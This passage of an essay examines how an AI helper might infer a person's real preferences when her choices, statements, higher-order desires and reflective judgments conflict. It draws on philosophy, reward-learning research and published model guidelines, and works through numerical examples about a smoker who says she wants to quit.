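| Choices | Keeps her supplied | Leaves him to his distractions | Plays pop |
| Statements | Withholds cigarettes after she says "I want to quit", and fetches one when she asks | Holds him to the plan he announced last night, until he asks for a postponement | Plays pop or quartets, depending on the question it asked |
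| Second-order preferences | Weakens her craving, even if she is only ashamed of it | Blocks his distractions if he disowns them, and otherwise has nothing to go on | Plays quartets, even when she is tired and wants pop |
| Reflective preferences | Probably helps her quit | Probably gets him to write, unless he would decide the report is pointless | Depends on whether the simulated reflection includes years of concerts |

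No row gives the right result for all three people. The statements row hardly counts as a rule, because two sincere statements from the same person lead the machine to do opposite things.

### Why should a higher-order desire win?

The husband's shame points to a more general objection. Watson asks why anybody has to care about their second-order desires. Frankfurt's wanton addict doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins, and someone could be just as indifferent about their second-order desires, then their third-order ones, and so on. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to the conflict only adds another competing desire and gives none of them special authority.

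Frankfurt saw the difficulty in his 1971 paper and answered that when a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no question about them remains. Watson thinks this is either a lame reply or an admission that higher-order desires aren't what matters. If a decisive commitment just means refusing to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives a desire its authority, a person could commit directly to a course of action, such as giving up smoking, and the hierarchy would be unnecessary.

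Frankfurt later tried to show that the point at which someone stops questioning their own desires need not be arbitrary. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts Frankfurt's comparison with arithmetic. A man who has checked a sum and found no conflict between his results can reasonably stop, because he has no reason to expect another check to change the answer. Similarly, a smoker who has asked herself whether she really disowns her craving, and finds no remaining doubt, can reasonably stop asking.

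The comparison helps explain when to stop, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Repeating a sum catches slips because they tend to differ from one attempt to the next. A man who was taught as a child that his desires are wicked will get the same answer every time he asks himself about them, so repeating the question doesn't make his answer more reliable.

In the 1990s Frankfurt moved to a different test, which he called satisfaction. According to Peeters, Frankfurt considers a person satisfied when nothing in her mind inclines her to change her mental state. This stops the regress without requiring her to decide anything. The test is dangerous for a machine to use, because a machine can make people satisfied. A smoker who has given up hope of quitting may also have no inclination to change.

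Encouraging people to disown their desires can hurt them too. Peeters describes the philosopher David Velleman's argument about Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the man made himself ill by trying to cut himself off from the hatred, which resembles what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas identification doesn't. That distinguishes the two processes, but it doesn't show that permanently opposing one of your own desires is good for you.

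Watson would replace the hierarchy with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A person's values are the principles and ends that, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, she would say define a good and defensible life. People usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only then want to act on the desire that matches it. On this view, the smoker's wish to lose her craving is evidence that she judges smoking not to be worth it, but only if the wish came from such a judgment and not from, say, her mother's disapproval.

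A machine can therefore learn more by asking a smoker "Is smoking worth it to you, and why?" than "Do you wish you didn't want to smoke?", because the second question invites her to report guilt rather than her judgment. Her answer may surprise the designer. Watson notes that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, and would feel they had lost something if the appetite went. One of his examples is the acquired craving for tobacco, which gives people a reason to end a fine meal with a smoke. A smoker could value that cigarette and still regret the other nineteen in the pack.

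Watson concedes that valuing is hard to define in terms of behaviour, and that a desire can temporarily affect what a person judges to be good. The smoker beside the ashtray may sincerely say that cigarettes are worth it, though she thought otherwise an hour earlier and will again an hour later. Watson would trust her judgement when she is calm, which raises the same doubt as Bernheim and Rangel's calm choices. He also imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them. If the man believes this sincerely and calmly, Watson's test counts his shame among his values and so does not protect him from it.

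### Treating every source as noisy evidence

A learner can combine the sources instead of ranking them. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of human behaviour as an approximately rational choice that gives some information about one underlying reward function. To interpret a behaviour, the designer specifies the options the person had and what each would have meant for the machine's actions. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the learner can infer that she thought its plan was worse than stopping. A row of shoes by the door is also evidence, because someone made the effort to line them up.

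If $r$ is a possible reward function and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the things the person did or said, their joint probability is

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\right)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp\left(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\right)}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of options she had on occasion $i$, $\psi_i$ translates each option into something the machine could do, and $\beta_i$ is how reliable that kind of evidence is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

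The formula doesn't require ranking the sources, and a weak signal can add to a strong one instead of being ignored. But it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed, and somebody has to supply each $\beta_i$. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

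### One smoker, four verdicts

Suppose a learner starts with even odds that the smoker wants to quit. It assumes that women who want to quit smoke on 70% of days and that other smokers do so on 95%. It also assumes that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second would say they want to quit. If she smokes today and says she wants to quit, the odds that she does are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.95} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} \approx 2.2$$

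This is a probability of about 0.69.

A designer with more faith in people's self-control might assume that a woman who wants to quit smokes on only 5% of days. The odds are then 0.16, and the probability falls to about 0.14. This assumption is reasonable because if one woman wants to smoke exactly as much as another wants to abstain, and both follow the Boltzmann formula with the same $\beta$, they will smoke on 95% and 5% of days respectively. Under the formula, anyone who prefers to abstain smokes on less than half of days, so a designer who assumes 70% has to put the craving into the planner.

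Now suppose the learner watches her smoke for 30 days and hears the statement once. If it treats the days as independent, it multiplies the odds that she wants to quit by 0.7/0.95 thirty times. The smoking outweighs the statement by the fourth day, and by the end of the month the probability that she wants to quit is about 0.0003.

The days aren't independent, though, because the same addiction affects all of them. Suppose that half the women who want to quit are so addicted that they smoke on 95% of days, like women who don't want to quit, while the other half smoke on 45%. The average is still 70%. A month of daily smoking practically rules out that she is in the less addicted half, but is no evidence against her being in the more addicted half. The probability that she wants to quit is then 0.60, and watching her for another year would hardly change it.

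| What the learner assumes about women who want to quit | What it observes | Probability that she wants to quit |
|---|---|---|
| They smoke on 70% of days | One day of smoking, one statement | 0.69 |
| They smoke on 5% of days | One day of smoking, one statement | 0.14 |
| They smoke on 70% of days, independently | Thirty days of smoking, one statement | 0.0003 |
| Half smoke on 95% of days and half on 45% | Thirty days of smoking, one statement | 0.60 |

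The smoker is the same in every row. The verdict depends on the designer's assumptions about how reliable her behaviour is and how much one day's smoking repeats the evidence from another. A designer who pools the sources still chooses between them by setting the numbers for these assumptions, but fewer people will notice the choice.

In the extreme case, a choice carries no information. Scanlon observes that it is only a coincidence that Frankfurt's willing addict acts on the desire he wants to act on, because he would have taken the drug anyway.

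### Can the learner measure reliability?

The learner could estimate $\beta$ from data. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give a person a known goal, estimate $\beta$ from how well her feedback serves it, and use that estimate to interpret her feedback about goals they don't know. In simulated grid worlds, this worked much better than the common default of $\beta = 1$ when the simulated person was very noisy. It did almost as well as using the true value. They report that it also helps when people make systematic errors, both in simulation and in a user study.

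They also found that overestimating a person's rationality does much more damage than underestimating it. If she never errs, the true reward function fits her choices best whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. If she does err, the probability of her mistake under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises, so the learner becomes confident in a wrong reward function. They therefore advise designers who can't measure $\beta$ to guess low.

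The advice is sound for the smoker, since a low $\beta$ for her smoking would keep a month of cigarettes from outweighing what she said. But the advice also applies to her statements, and a learner that gives both sources a low $\beta$ stays near even odds about what she prefers. That is reasonable if the learner can ask her more questions.

Measuring her $\beta$ is harder than measuring a player's in a grid world, because nobody can set her goal. An experimenter could pay her £20 for each day without a cigarette and count the days she smoked. But if she smoked on 14 days out of 20, she might be weak-willed, or she might think a day's smoking was worth more than £20.

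Pooling also assumes that every source is about the same thing. The listener's playlist shows what she wants to hear tonight, while her words describe a taste she wants to acquire, so a learner that pools them may miss that she feels strongly about both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions the alternative of using different kinds of feedback for different purposes, such as one to learn the objective and another to learn safety constraints. Similarly, a machine that orders the smoker's cigarettes could choose the brand based on her purchases and the number of packets based on her considered judgment. The designer has then decided which source governs which question, even if the division sounds sensible.

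### When the sources stop agreeing

In 2018 Armstrong argued that nobody can decide well which source to privilege without a theory of what human values are. He compared what people choose, what they say, what they regret and what an idealised process would endorse to weather measurements. In a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature are correlated, so any of them will do as a measure of the weather. When the town gets its first rainstorm, that correlation breaks down and the measurements are no longer interchangeable.

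In everyday life, the different ways of finding out what people want agree. For example, someone who regrets a purchase usually complains about it and doesn't repeat it. A powerful AI could take people far outside everyday life, and we would want it to make some unfamiliar changes, such as ending absolute poverty. The methods could then all give different answers. Armstrong thought it would be a mistake to ask whether to follow regret or stated preferences in that situation, because neither would still measure anything. To pick the method that best matches human values, we would need to know what those values are.

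He added that each method also fails in ordinary situations if we apply it naively. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose, so a learner that assumed they wanted to win would have misread their play. Nobody expects candour from a witness in a courtroom, and people pay to be frightened by films. We allow for these cases easily, but we can't write down how, and we don't always agree. For example, psychiatrists treat some behaviour as illness that certain economists would call an unusual preference. If a designer patches each failure as it turns up, the patches will themselves need fixing.

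This argument is persuasive about the need for judgment, and the smoker's case supports it, since the sources of evidence about her preferences conflict even in everyday situations. It is less clear that a theory would resolve the conflict, because economists have had theories of behaviour like hers for decades, and those theories have different implications for whether to take her cigarettes away.

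Steiner questioned whether there is anything for the theory to match. Commenting on Armstrong's later research agenda, he wrote that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some way of modelling her. On this view, once the designers have fixed a model of the person and a procedure for learning values, the machine has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. The aim was always to model people as well as possible in the way they want to be modelled. Steiner found this counterintuitive but liberating. Armstrong largely agreed, and said it was one reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function instead of learning one.

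If Steiner is right, the smoker's machine can't discover that its procedure was wrong about her. She and other people still can, because they can compare its conclusion with their own judgment. That is a strong reason to let her complaints change the procedure as well as the machine's estimate of what she wants. But his standard, that the machine should model her as she wants to be modelled, doesn't determine which source to privilege, because the machine can learn how she wants to be modelled only from her choices, her words and her reflections.

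### A standard for the helper instead of the smoker

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the search for the right preference is misguided. A person's preferences change with context and over time and depend on the people around her, and sometimes she has no preference. Correcting preferences for ignorance doesn't help when an addictive environment has changed them, because the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones.

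They would instead align a machine with standards suited to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, this means the ideal of a good assistant, who

- stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume that her preference in one setting carries over to another
- helps her to make an informed decision when the options are hard to compare, without claiming to know which is best
- understands that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them grow without manipulating them
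- respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

They argue that developers partly do this already, because a rater who compares two chatbot answers for helpfulness judges how well each meets a standard, and the machine learns that standard from her judgments.

Roles can explain why two systems should respond differently to the same preferences, which the rankings can't. A supermarket's ordering system should probably add cigarettes to the smoker's basket when she asks, but a coach she has hired to help her quit should not, even though her preferences are the same in both conversations. The listener's music player and her music teacher differ in the same way.

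The ideal is much less definite for a general-purpose assistant. When the smoker asks for a cigarette, the assistant could respect her autonomy by fetching it, or give her values priority by reminding her that she wants to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to negotiate the standards, and that the assistant must still learn what each user prefers. The sources therefore still conflict, but the conflict is less urgent because an assistant can behave well towards someone without settling what she really wants.

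Edelman and colleagues go further, arguing that repairs such as excluding choices made under addiction or adding meta-preferences rely on outside judgments and can only remove distorted preferences, not identify what the person cares about. Even choosing the questions requires a view of values, because a machine could ask about endless comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, it has to know to ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. In their example of a better approach, an assistant asks what a user means by health and learns that she means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. That answer would matter to a smoker choosing between a grim year of withdrawal and a gradual reduction.

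AI companies' published instructions to their models resemble the ideal of a good assistant more than any ranking of sources. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says the model should attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. It treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. If a legal activity endangers only the user, the model should generally favour her autonomy. OpenAI often revises its equivalent, the Model Spec. The February 2025 version tells the model to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's longer-term goals, but to comply if she insists and no higher rule forbids it.

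Under either document, a chatbot could remind the smoker that she wanted to quit, but it would then probably help her order the cigarettes. Her present request usually outweighs the preference she endorses. This is a defensible policy for a chatbot that knows little about her and can't see her face. It is less helpful to someone who has asked in advance to be refused, because the model has to decide which of their two requests to respect.

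Edelman and colleagues class the Model Spec among approaches that state values in plain text without explaining what a value is or how values relate to one another. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and need constant patching, and Armstrong makes the same complaint. But the smoker can read a text and dispute it, which she can't easily do with the $\beta$ in a reward model.

### What a helper can do while unsure

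A helper who can't tell whether the smoker wants to quit still has to decide what to do when she reaches for the packet. Some actions are worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities that she wants to quit, because they do little harm if he is wrong about what she wants.

Suppose throwing away a smoker's cigarettes is worth 10 to her if she wants to quit and −20 if she doesn't. Offering her a lockbox, which she can refuse, is worth 6 if she wants to quit and −1 if she doesn't, because the offer annoys her.

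| | If she wants to quit | If she doesn't | Expected value at 0.69 | Expected value at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cigarettes alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Throw them away | 10 | −20 | 0.7 | −15.9 |
| Offer a lockbox | 6 | −1 | 3.8 | about 0 |

The offer is the best of these actions whenever the probability that she wants to quit is between about 0.14 and 0.83. Two designers who disagreed about her self-control could therefore both accept the offer, but they would not both accept throwing the cigarettes away, which is disastrous if the second designer is right. The offer doesn't help if the learner has reached a probability of 0.0003 by counting the same addiction thirty times, which is another reason to choose a low estimate of reliability.

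Her answer is also evidence of whether she wants to quit. Suppose 60% of smokers who want to quit would accept the box, compared with 5% of those who don't. If she accepts, the probability that she wants to quit rises from 0.69 to 0.96. If she refuses, it falls to 0.48, so the helper is unsure but can ask again just as easily.

Jeon and colleagues give a general rule for choosing what to ask: the machine estimates how much each kind of question would reduce its uncertainty and picks the best, allowing for the time the person needs to answer. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on the person, because comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when she acts very erratically. A smoker's day is a sort of demonstration, but a poor one if she has a strong craving. Asking her to compare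 two ways of spending next month may be more useful than watching her for another week.

How she responds can be evidence too. Jeon and colleagues suggest that when people can give several kinds of feedback, a machine should learn from which kind they pick. If the smoker has a lockbox and uses it only on weekdays, she may be showing the helper that she wants to smoke at weekends. He should check with her, since she may have forgotten to use it.

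For the report writer, the equivalent offer is a deadline he sets himself. The helper can ask on Monday evening whether the report is worth writing, because the writer will find that easier to answer honestly before he has failed to write it. If he says it is, the helper can block his distractions for the first hour of the morning and see whether he keeps the arrangement. This test is worth doing even if he loses an hour to a pointless report.

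The listener needs her options kept open more than a commitment. The machine can include one quartet in an evening of pop, tell her what to listen for, and ask every few weeks whether she wants more quartets or fewer. It shouldn't hide the pop, because aspiration can fail and she may want her old taste back. It also shouldn't stop playing quartets at the first sign of boredom if she has asked it not to.

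All of these offers leave the person in control, but she still has to exercise that control at a particular moment. A lockbox that the smoker can open whenever she likes won't help her during a craving, and one she can never open binds her permanently to the decision she made on the day she bought it. She could instead set the box to open after a delay, such as an hour, and be free to change the delay with a day's notice. This still favours the preferences she has when planning over those she has during a craving, so it doesn't avoid the normative assumption. But it limits that advantage to one day, and she can read, understand and change the terms herself.
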